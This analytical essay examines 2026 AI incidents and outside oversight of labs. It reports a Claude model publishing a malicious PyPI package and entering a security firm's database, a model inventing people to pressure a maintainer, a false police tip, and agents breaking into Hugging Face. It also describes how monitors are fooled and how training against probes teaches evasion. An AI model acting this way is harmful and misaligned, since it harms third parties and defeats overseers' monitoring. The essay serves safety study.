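On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during three cybersecurity exercises. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's machine. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's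 database.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning, and Anthropic took this as evidence that the model had attacked real targets by mistake. CFO Dive quoted the company's suggestion that "simple fixes", such as a clearer prompt about which systems were in scope, would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

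Anthropic revised this account in its assessment of 9 September. It now blamed "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and "recklessness", in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have relied only on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

Most of the evidence for the new account comes from behavioural experiments. The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the history. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly expressed that judgement in its reasoning in about 1% of cases.

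In another experiment, the researchers replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replies in which the model admitted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the rate at which it went ahead stayed at roughly 45%. It abandoned the original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of the replays.

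These experiments also cast doubt on whether telling the model the task's scope is enough. A reminder of the scope stopped the model 90% of the time when researchers inserted it immediately before a harmful action, but 40% of the time when they inserted it three turns earlier. A clear instruction at the start might still have worked better, because the attack was already under way in these replays.

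The researchers then examined activations to see whether the model's internal state matched what it wrote. They used NLAs and the template lens (T-lens), which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. If an activation resembles those that usually come before "perhaps", the model may be representing doubt that it doesn't express.

| Model and tool | What the researchers examined | What they found |
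|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, T-lens | Sentences that called the environment simulated | Signs of words such as "perhaps" and "probably" at 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in a matched control |
| Mythos 5, NLA | 234 actions whose reasoning referred to a simulation | 44 (19%) with a description suggesting that the environment was real |
| Mythos 5, NLA | 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless | 103 (4%) with repeated signs of rationalising |
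| Internal research model, NLA | 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on | 10 (5%) with repeated signs of rationalising |

Anthropic calls this evidence weak and inconclusive, which seems right. NLAs sometimes invent details. To interpret the 19%, a reader would also need to know how often an NLA produces the word "real" when the model is in a genuine simulation. The rationalising may also be less sinister than it sounds, because a model writing an argument for continuing is "building a justification", and an NLA might simply be describing the text.

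For the internal research model, the researchers also searched answers in which it accepted that its targets were real and stopped, and found no reliable signs of rationalising. This control seems useful, but it is very small if it consists of only the 15 remaining answers to the same question. At a rate of 5%, 15 answers would produce no hits about half the time by chance.

Anthropic published the white-box results and their flaws, even though the results are unfavourable to the company. They hint that Mythos 5 may have known more than it admitted. They also count against the reassuring explanation Anthropic had given in July, which came from a quick reading of the model's own words rather than from interpretability.

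An offline monitor, which uses another Claude model to review transcripts for dangerous behaviour, made a similar mistake when Anthropic tested it on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning and showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Tools that look at activations could be valuable in such cases if they became much more reliable.

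The investigation led Anthropic to add the misconfigured exercise and similar scenarios to its pre-release tests, and to plan changes that would make the offline monitor harder to persuade. But the behavioural findings alone justified these changes. It's hard to name anything Anthropic would have done differently if the white-box results had shown no problems.

Outsiders can check part of the analysis. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can read the model's reasoning and decide whether "biased" is a fair description, but nobody outside the company can run an NLA on it. The work relied heavily on language models to grade outputs, and the researchers could not verify all the grades by hand. When Anthropic widened its search for similar incidents to 481 million transcripts, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic filter had flagged.

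Better outside evidence came from another incident with Mythos 5, in a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no product to protect. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports on the separate analyses that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI found that the model often carried on after learning that its target was a real person with no part in the test, which supports Anthropic's September account.

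### The letter to Congress

On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to Anthropic about the incidents and asked for the logs. The company replied on 24 August but did not include them. Mowshowitz reproduces criticisms by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who quotes a letter to Congress that is apparently this reply. In it, Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals".

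A week later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Calvin says that Anthropic later walked the letter back. Ethan Perez, a researcher at the company, said publicly that the statement was a mistake and did not reflect Anthropic's best understanding of what had happened. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has replied to Calvin at length and, by Mowshowitz's account, agrees that Anthropic could have handled the letter better.

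The sentence in the letter may be true if taken literally. In September, Anthropic still reported no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercises or had tried to conceal what they did. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, took a similar view of the fourth incident, which Anthropic had only just found. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* quotes him describing that model as "fundamentally confused" about what was happening.

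But a model can be dangerous without having a secret goal, as Mythos 5 was. A member of Congress who read that sentence would probably have blamed the test environment rather than Claude. Critics of interpretability worry about this kind of reassurance, and here it happened without any interpretability research.

In his reply of 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that nobody outside Anthropic could test its claims while it withheld the logs, including the claim that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented all three incidents. He also pointed out that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic has since released the one transcript and reported that its cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents. This answers part of Casar's complaint, but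 Anthropic tested the classifiers itself.

### METR's reviews of the risk reports

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before or after publication. The first was a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In it, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by these models was very low but not negligible (METR, 2025), and METR agreed.

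METR (2026) then reviewed two versions of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, one from February and a revision it received in March. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR could compare all this with its own measurements of how long a task the model can complete. Of this evidence, readers of the public report can look up only METR's measurements.

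In a heading, Mowshowitz summarizes METR's more recent view of the risk report as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. These positions are compatible because a developer usually supports a claim of low risk with several arguments, for example that the model lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe, that its goals appear benign and that monitors would catch misbehavior. A reviewer can find the argument about goals unconvincing and still accept the conclusion because of the model's limited skill.

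Interpretability mostly supports the argument about goals, so METR's agreement that the risk is low doesn't show that the internal evidence is sound. As models become more capable, the argument that their skills are limited will weaken, and developers will need better evidence about goals than they need today.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in August, from very low to low. In the report that gave the new estimate, Anthropic also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons had not covered some contractors' conversations for about eleven months.

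METR has since agreed to investigate the break-ins. It also has employee-level access to Anthropic's systems and, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, may publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. An outsider with that access could in principle check an NLA result on the original model, which no reader of a system card can do.

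### What a favourable reading is worth to Anthropic

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially to gain a unique advantage, especially in industries that need explanations for decisions. He suggested that rivals who disliked this should invest more in interpretability themselves. He also compared the goal of interpretability to a brain scan for AI and said Anthropic was aiming for interpretability that could reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

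A bank that must explain why it refused a mortgage is an obvious customer for interpretability. Its demand for correct explanations could improve the science. But the bank would also pay for explanations that only sound correct if nobody could tell the difference, and Anthropic would be the main judge of whether an explanation was correct.

Whether the safety reports inform or reassure became more important in October 2026, when Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts the company's expected value at over $1 trillion. The risks fill more than a quarter of the prospectus's 335 pages and include models that resist shutdown, use blackmail to stay in operation or break into third parties' systems.

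Anthropic tells investors that a serious safety incident could hurt its business by damaging its reputation and prompting public backlash and new regulation, even if another company's model caused the incident. But safety also helps it win customers. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* describes AI's enormous risk and potential together as, in some ways, Anthropic's "main selling point". A company in this position benefits from an internal audit that finds no problems, even if the audit was unable to detect them.

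American law, however, requires a company that sells shares to disclose its risks in the prospectus. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common in such filings, so the length of Anthropic's list alone isn't a sign of unusual candour. Mowshowitz read the filing closely and thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. By his reading, the filing mentions the risk to humanity's survival only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. If he is right, Anthropic's researchers give readers a more alarming picture than its prospectus does.

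Anthropic's commercial interests also give it a reason to avoid false reassurance. If it told customers and investors that a model was safe and the model then caused a disaster, the earlier claim would make the damage to the company worse. This should discourage outright falsehood, but it does less to discourage a generous reading of weak evidence, especially when a bad outcome is unlikely or years away.

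### Replies to the charge

Anthropic's best defence is how much bad news it publishes. Its researchers published the awkward findings about Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and reported how rarely their investigator agent found the planted motive. A company that wanted only to reassure people would have left out all three. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he was at first sceptical of the periodic reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts it didn't have to.

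He adds the condition that Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst. Nobody outside the company can confirm this, and its record on timing is mixed. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions by Claude, some of them on government websites. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic had discovered the cases in late September and notified the agencies itself, so this doesn't look like a cover-up. But the Philadelphia police announced the incident on the same day as Anthropic's disclosure, and it is easier to disclose something that is about to become public anyway.

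The other reply comes from interpretability researchers who warn against overconfidence in their own tools. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind rejected the idea that looking inside a model is the one dependable way to tell whether it is deceiving people. He argued that researchers could rule out deception only if they were sure they had missed nothing, and that current tools leave part of every model unexplained. Even a thorough search could miss something that the model represents in an unfamiliar way.

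Nanda still recommends using interpretability as one layer of defence among several, each of which might catch what the others miss. He thinks behavioural tests have serious weaknesses too, since a capable model could behave well whenever its input looks like a test. The arithmetic above supports using several layers as long as they fail for different reasons.

Nanda's essay is good evidence against the broadest form of the charge, because it makes a "clean" internal audit less useful to any company that might advertise one, including his employer. But he was writing as a researcher, and a company's lawyers and press officers don't have to adopt his standards. The letter to Congress shows how far their standards can differ from his.

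Nanda's view also conflicts with Amodei's target for 2027. When Anthropic investigated the Mythos 5 incident in September 2026, its researchers had the full transcript, the model's weights and a good idea of where the model had gone wrong. They still couldn't establish whether its activations represented the fact that the internet was real.

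## Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability

Interpretability is the whole business of Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2024, while for Anthropic and Google DeepMind it is a sideline. Goodfire has no chatbot of its own, so it has less reason than Anthropic or OpenAI to want a particular model to look safe, but it has to convince customers that looking inside a model is worth paying for.

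### What customers want from it

Goodfire's early platform, Ember, let users find and adjust features inside a model. Its newer product, Silico, is an AI agent that does interpretability research. According to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, Silico takes a research goal from a customer, plans the experiments, runs them across many computers and returns results that people can inspect. Its methods include linear probes, sparse autoencoders and tools that trace a behaviour back to the training data.

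Some customers want to debug a language model. In one published case, Goodfire used open post-training data and code from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). It was trying to solve a problem that arises when developers train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This training is meant to make the model more helpful, but it can also weaken a safeguard or strengthen a habit that nobody thought to test for (Ai2, 2026). A developer who can trace the habit to particular pairs can change those pairs.

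Others want to monitor a model during training or after release. In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire also offers to help design a model's training, which is the most disputed part of its business.

The third market is science, where a customer's model may have learned something that no person knows. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, used Goodfire's tools on Evo 2, its model of DNA. With the Mayo Clinic, Goodfire is studying how genomics models represent biology, partly to help doctors judge whether a prediction is sound. Goodfire and the company Prima Mente examined a model of epigenetic data (chemical marks that affect how genes work) and reported a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. In its own funding announcement, Goodfire makes the large claim that this is the first major discovery in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering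 a foundation model.

Biology is probably the best of these markets for the science of interpretability, because customers will find out whether a biomarker works in the next group of patients, and one that doesn't is worthless.

### Funding and OpenAI's approach

Goodfire first raised $7 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Lightspeed. Menlo Ventures led the next round, of $50 million, and Anthropic took part (Silicon Valley Daily, *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A*, 2025). Dario Amodei said the investment reflected Anthropic's belief that mechanistic interpretability was among the best ways to make neural networks understandable and steerable. In February 2026, Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

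Anthropic reportedly contributed $1 million of the $50 million round. The figure comes from The Information, a technology news outlet, as relayed by the Chinese site IT之家, which adds that this was Anthropic's first direct investment in another start-up.

In November 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand why its models had caused security breaches. According to IT之家's summary, people familiar with the matter said that a senior OpenAI executive had suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, or making some other commercial arrangement. The price would have been over four times Goodfire's February valuation.

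The talks reportedly failed because Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several AI developers. Accounts of the price and the talks come from unnamed sources, and a suggestion by one executive isn't necessarily a formal bid. The reported motive is commercial, though Goodfire may also have wanted to keep its research open to others.

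The Information reported in a companion piece, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. The work in question is most likely Cammarata's argument, based on Qwen3-32B, that single neurons are mostly not very tangled. This argument is controversial because it makes sparse autoencoders look less necessary.

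If he is right, the finding would clearly be useful at OpenAI. A dictionary fits one version of a model and may fit badly once training has changed the weights. Researchers who could read the neurons directly wouldn't need to train a new dictionary for each checkpoint. But the finding might be awkward for a company that sells interpretability, because anyone with the weights already has the neurons.

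### Model forensics inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced another collaboration with Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company.

Goodfire describes its role as "model forensics". Its researchers will work at OpenAI and use Goodfire's platform to watch training runs. They will look in the model's internal computations for known risks and for odd behaviour that ordinary monitoring might miss. When they find something, they will help find the cause and correct it. According to IT之家, their access includes internal signals from training and related technical resources.

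This is more access than any academic in the earlier cases had. Goodfire might be able to see a frontier model develop an unwanted behavior early enough to do something about it.

The extent of Goodfire's access is less clear. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's general list of what assessors may receive, which includes checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data. But OpenAI says access depends on what each assessment needs, so the list doesn't show what Goodfire gets. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four and complains that nobody has defined the "deep access" Goodfire was promised.

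The "primary audience" for the findings is OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work proceeds, but IT之家 describes this as gradually releasing part of the results, so readers outside OpenAI will probably see only some of the findings.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz writes that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work and that he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. Both remarks seem fair. A consultant who finds a fault during training and tells the engineers that afternoon may do more good than an auditor who publishes it six months later. But OpenAI presents this work as independent assessment, and the public can't tell from a private fix whether the model was safe.

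### The dispute over training on internal signals

Goodfire wants to use interpretability to shape models as well as examine them, an approach it calls "intentional design". It argues that developers now feed a model a great deal of data, watch a few training curves, and mostly don't know what the model has learned or why. If developers can see inside the model, Goodfire argues, they should use what they see to teach it more precisely. In an interview with Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, Goodfire staff described a future in which experts give a model goals and constraints directly.

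Many safety researchers consider this dangerous. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Mowshowitz argued that developers should train a model only on its final outputs, never on the signals they use to check how it produced them.

To see why, suppose a probe reads a model's activations $h_\theta$ and estimates the probability $p$ that an answer contains an invented fact. The developer subtracts this from the reward during training:

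$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, p(h_\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\lambda$ for the size of the penalty. Training changes the weights to raise $R$. The model can raise $R$ by inventing fewer facts, or by still inventing them but representing them in a way the probe doesn't detect. The formula doesn't favour either change, so the result depends on which is easier to learn.

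A hypothetical example shows how hard it is to tell whether a model has improved or learned to evade the probe. Out of 1,000 answers, 200 contain an invented fact, and the probe flags 160 of these. After training, it flags 16. The model may now give only 20 such answers, with the probe still catching 80% of them. But it could also still give 200, having learned to evade the probe. The developer sees 16 flags in either case, and in the second case training has also ruined the probe.

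Experimental evidence supports this worry. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing down the plan. In *RL-Obfuscation* (2025), Gupta and Jenner rewarded language models for evading monitors that read their activations rather than their text. The models easily fooled monitors that judge one token at a time, and often fooled similar monitors that they hadn't trained against. Monitors that combine evidence from a whole passage were much harder to fool. This was a harsh test, since the researchers deliberately trained the models to evade detection.

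*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) describes an experiment closer to what a well-meaning developer might do. Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector to help decide which answers to reward. In some runs, the model learned to get past the detector and deceived more than 85% of the time. But the same procedure produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or training kept the model close to its original state.

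Goodfire's best reply is also an experiment. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), its researchers used probes for invented facts to train Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's open-weight models. They reported that the resulting system was 58% less likely to hallucinate and did as well as before on standard benchmarks. The probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text, so the penalty became

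$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, p(h_0(y))$$

where $y$ is the text and $h_0$ stands for the frozen copy's activations. The model in training can't lower this penalty by rearranging its own activations, because the probe never looks at them. It can only change what it writes.

That blocks one way of evading the probe, but the model might still learn to phrase false claims so that the probe misses them when it reads the frozen copy. Somebody therefore still has to check the facts without the probe. The result also covers only one behaviour in a fairly small model. Hallucinations are relatively easy to check because people can look up whether a claim is true. With a hidden goal, there may be nothing to look up, and the internal measurement could be the only warning.

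So the evidence supports keeping some measurements entirely out of training, but not banning the technique completely. Keeping measurements out still isn't a full solution, because evasion carried over well to similar monitors in Gupta and Jenner's experiment.

The amount of pressure also matters. If Goodfire finds a bad batch of training examples at OpenAI and the engineers delete it, that single use of interpretability gives the model little chance to learn evasion, whereas a penalty applied at millions of training steps gives it many. But an engineer who retrains a model until an interpretability warning disappears, then releases that version, is also selecting for models that don't set off the warning. "Debugging" could mean any of these, and it isn't clear from public descriptions of Goodfire's work at OpenAI which one applies.

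### What Goodfire gives away

Outsiders could run some of Goodfire's early releases. In January 2025, it published sparse autoencoders for two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and in April it added two for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Each autoencoder covers a single layer, so the set is far less complete than Gemma Scope. But the largest model Gemma Scope covers has 27 billion parameters, and hardly any university could have trained a sparse autoencoder for R1.

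The company was already controlling access to part of its work. Before releasing Ember, Goodfire removed features associated with harmful content and malicious behaviour. Safety researchers who wanted to study those features had to ask Goodfire, which decided whom to admit. The precaution is reasonable because Ember lets people strengthen features, but it also hid the ones that safety researchers would probably most want to see.

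In 2026, Goodfire has mostly published papers and technical posts. Its research covers how to predict, before training, what a model will learn from a dataset, and how to detect evaluation awareness from a model's raw output scores. Goodfire has also described how it collects activations from a trillion-parameter model, a method that would be useful to a university group if the group could afford the machines.

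| Output | Who gets it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders for Llama and DeepSeek R1 (2025) | Anyone | The features themselves, on the same model |
| Research on open models, such as the work with Ai2's data | Anyone who reads it | Much of the result, given the same model and data |
| Silico | Customers | Whether it helps with their own models |
| Model forensics at OpenAI | OpenAI's researchers first, then the public in part | Very little without OpenAI's models |

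The change could have causes other than growing secrecy. In early 2025 Goodfire was a small company trying to become better known, and free dictionaries for popular models are good advertising. Sparse autoencoders also became less popular that year, after DeepMind and others published disappointing results with them, so Goodfire may have had less reason to train more. Still, a company that sells an agent for interpretability research has a reason to keep the best version for paying customers.

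Selling affects the choice of questions more subtly. Hallucinations, faulty training data and disease biomarkers are all worth studying, and all have buyers. Goodfire says it will keep investing in basic research, and its staff have done work with no obvious customer, such as tracing how GPT-2 completes a range of years. Selling is more likely to discourage comparisons that make the product look bad. AxBench could report that simple baselines beat expensive dictionaries because the Stanford team had no dictionary to sell. If a linear probe would serve a vendor's customers just as well, the vendor has a reason not to dwell on it. Goodfire has raised over $200 million, so it can afford to run such comparisons on its own product, and how often it publishes unfavourable results would be a good measure of its candour.

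### Independence through several customers

A company that assesses its own customer has a conflict of interest even if everyone involved is honest. Goodfire reportedly plans to grow by selling to AI developers, and OpenAI is one of the largest. If Goodfire's researchers find something alarming at OpenAI, they will have to decide how strongly to say so in public, knowing that the next contract may depend on what they say. Goodfire also gains if the project appears to succeed, since that shows other developers that its tools work on frontier models.

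Having several customers makes an interpretability company less dependent on any one of them. If OpenAI supplied a tenth of Goodfire's revenue, Goodfire could survive losing it, whereas a company that got most of its money from OpenAI could not. By declining to be bought, Goodfire kept the option to stop working with a customer. A subsidiary of OpenAI would not have had that option, and its methods might have become available only to OpenAI.

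Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a vendor that publishes an embarrassing finding about one of them could frighten off the rest. Customers in biology may protect a vendor from this risk better than a second AI laboratory would, because a customer like the Mayo Clinic has no reason to care whether a finding embarrasses OpenAI.

Goodfire's investors may have an incentive in the other direction. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, reportedly invested $1 million in Goodfire, and two other backers, Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed, have invested far more in Anthropic than in Goodfire. These investors would arguably gain from bad news about OpenAI. But $1 million is too little to buy much influence over a company worth over a billion, and OpenAI evidently accepted the connection, since it gave Goodfire access.

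A vendor with several frontier customers could also compare the internals of their closed models, which no developer can do alone because it lacks access to its competitors' models. If Anthropic and OpenAI both hired Goodfire, its researchers could run the same test on Claude and GPT-6 Astra and find out whether a mechanism in one also appears in the other. Academics now have to guess at this using surrogate models. Both customers would have to agree to publication, and neither would want to publish a comparison in which its model came second.

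## Outside assessors inside OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four organisations, including Goodfire, work inside the company. Stephen Casper and colleagues had already made the case for this kind of access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), where they argued that nobody can rigorously audit a model by testing only its outputs.

Rare failures show why. Suppose, for illustration, that a model does something dangerous on one prompt in a million. A tester who tries $n$ random prompts sees no failure with probability

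$$(1 - 10^{-6})^n \approx e^{-n/1{,}000{,}000}$$

With 100,000 prompts, that is about 90%. A popular product might handle a billion prompts, which would produce about a thousand failures.

A tester with white-box access can use the model's weights to calculate which small changes to a prompt, or to the activations, push the model towards a dangerous answer, instead of waiting for a failure to turn up. They can also fine-tune the model to find out whether safety training removed an ability or only hid it, and they can look for the mechanism behind a behaviour. Casper and colleagues also recommend "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests.

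Apollo Research tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend). Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final checkpoint shortly before release isn't enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, many risks depend on the company's monitors and procedures as much as on the model, and a model may behave well because it recognises the test.

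Apollo does this sort of work, so it benefits if developers accept the argument. But an incident in July 2026 supports the argument. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models, and no test of a finished product could have prevented that.

### From remote tests to work on site

OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had already given outside testers early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the candidates for release. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company worked with a range of outside testers.

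These testers often worked remotely. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June through an API that gave it access to the final model, to a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and to the model's raw chain of thought. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on the evaluation.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigate on its premises for a total of six days. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first offered two days, then invited them back twice. There was so much material that the researchers handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or overconfident. According to METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reposted by beSpacific,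 OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report notes.

METR and Redwood also tried a longer arrangement, from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. CNA reports that OpenAI had both researchers accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says it has patched them, but the researchers haven't verified the fixes.

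OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than two months after the work ended. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and unlike in the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. Readers therefore can't tell how much is missing from the summary, or whether the missing material would change their view. The two organisations said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

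Between the pilot and the summary, Sam Altman promised much broader access. On 12 September, Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the companies' commitments but warned that embedded evaluations might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

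OpenAI soon published its own expectations for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles, including time for OpenAI to fix problems before anyone publishes them. This kind of delay is normal for security flaws, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. The delay is harder to justify for a finding about a model's behavior, which a developer may need months of retraining to fix.

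### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI then announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave. The terms of these agreements differ considerably.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and duration | Six people for four months | Two assessments planned, the scope of the second not yet agreed | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | Interpretability researchers; term unclear |
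| Models and checkpoints | Selected public and unreleased models, and training checkpoints | Checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | Internal models during training |
| Training data | Relevant data, and records of interventions in training | Records of what the model did in training and tests | Transcripts from earlier training and test runs | Unclear |
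| Contact with employees | People on an approved list; others only after Apollo involves OpenAI | Unclear | Researchers who can provide context | OpenAI's researchers, who are the main audience for the findings |
| Redaction by OpenAI | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
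| Publication | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | One report, on released models only | Some findings as the work proceeds |

In October, METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment at a developer, in which outside researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment is narrower. It covers misaligned behaviour in one training run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and change its searches and experiments as it learns more.

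By contrast, Transluce will review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating). This matters because readers of safety reports usually see a developer's test results without knowing how good the tests are.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and decides on each request for further access. But Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace.

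Transluce can also take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the unredacted report, so someone other than the managers responsible for the model will be able to read all of it.

The worst restriction is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Transluce could tell the public if it found that OpenAI's tests missed deception in a released model, but it could tell only OpenAI and the committee if it found the same problem in an unreleased model that OpenAI's staff were already using. Apollo's argument for embedded evaluation starts from the danger of models in internal use, so the restriction hides the results that may matter most.

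### Apollo's four claims and what it can publish

Apollo Research has the longest stated engagement of the four. Its 2026 paper, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, describes six people working within OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors.

The assessment tests four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
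- Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo Research had set out nearly the same claims six weeks earlier in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), saying that any developer must be able to make them with confidence before it continues. Here an outsider framed the questions and OpenAI accepted them. That counts against the view that OpenAI only lets outsiders investigate what suits it, although OpenAI still selects the models and the data.

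Apollo will publish one report on the incentives in training and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Each will cover methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions Apollo couldn't assess. Under the terms Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

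This rule is good but has an obvious weakness. OpenAI could remove a training example that shows how a model learned to deceive, saying it reveals the company's methods. Apollo could still publish the conclusion and say that some of the evidence is missing, but readers would know only that Apollo believed the claim and would be unable to judge it for themselves.

The rules on publishing what employees say are stricter. Suppose an engineer on the approved list tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example by finding the gap in the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

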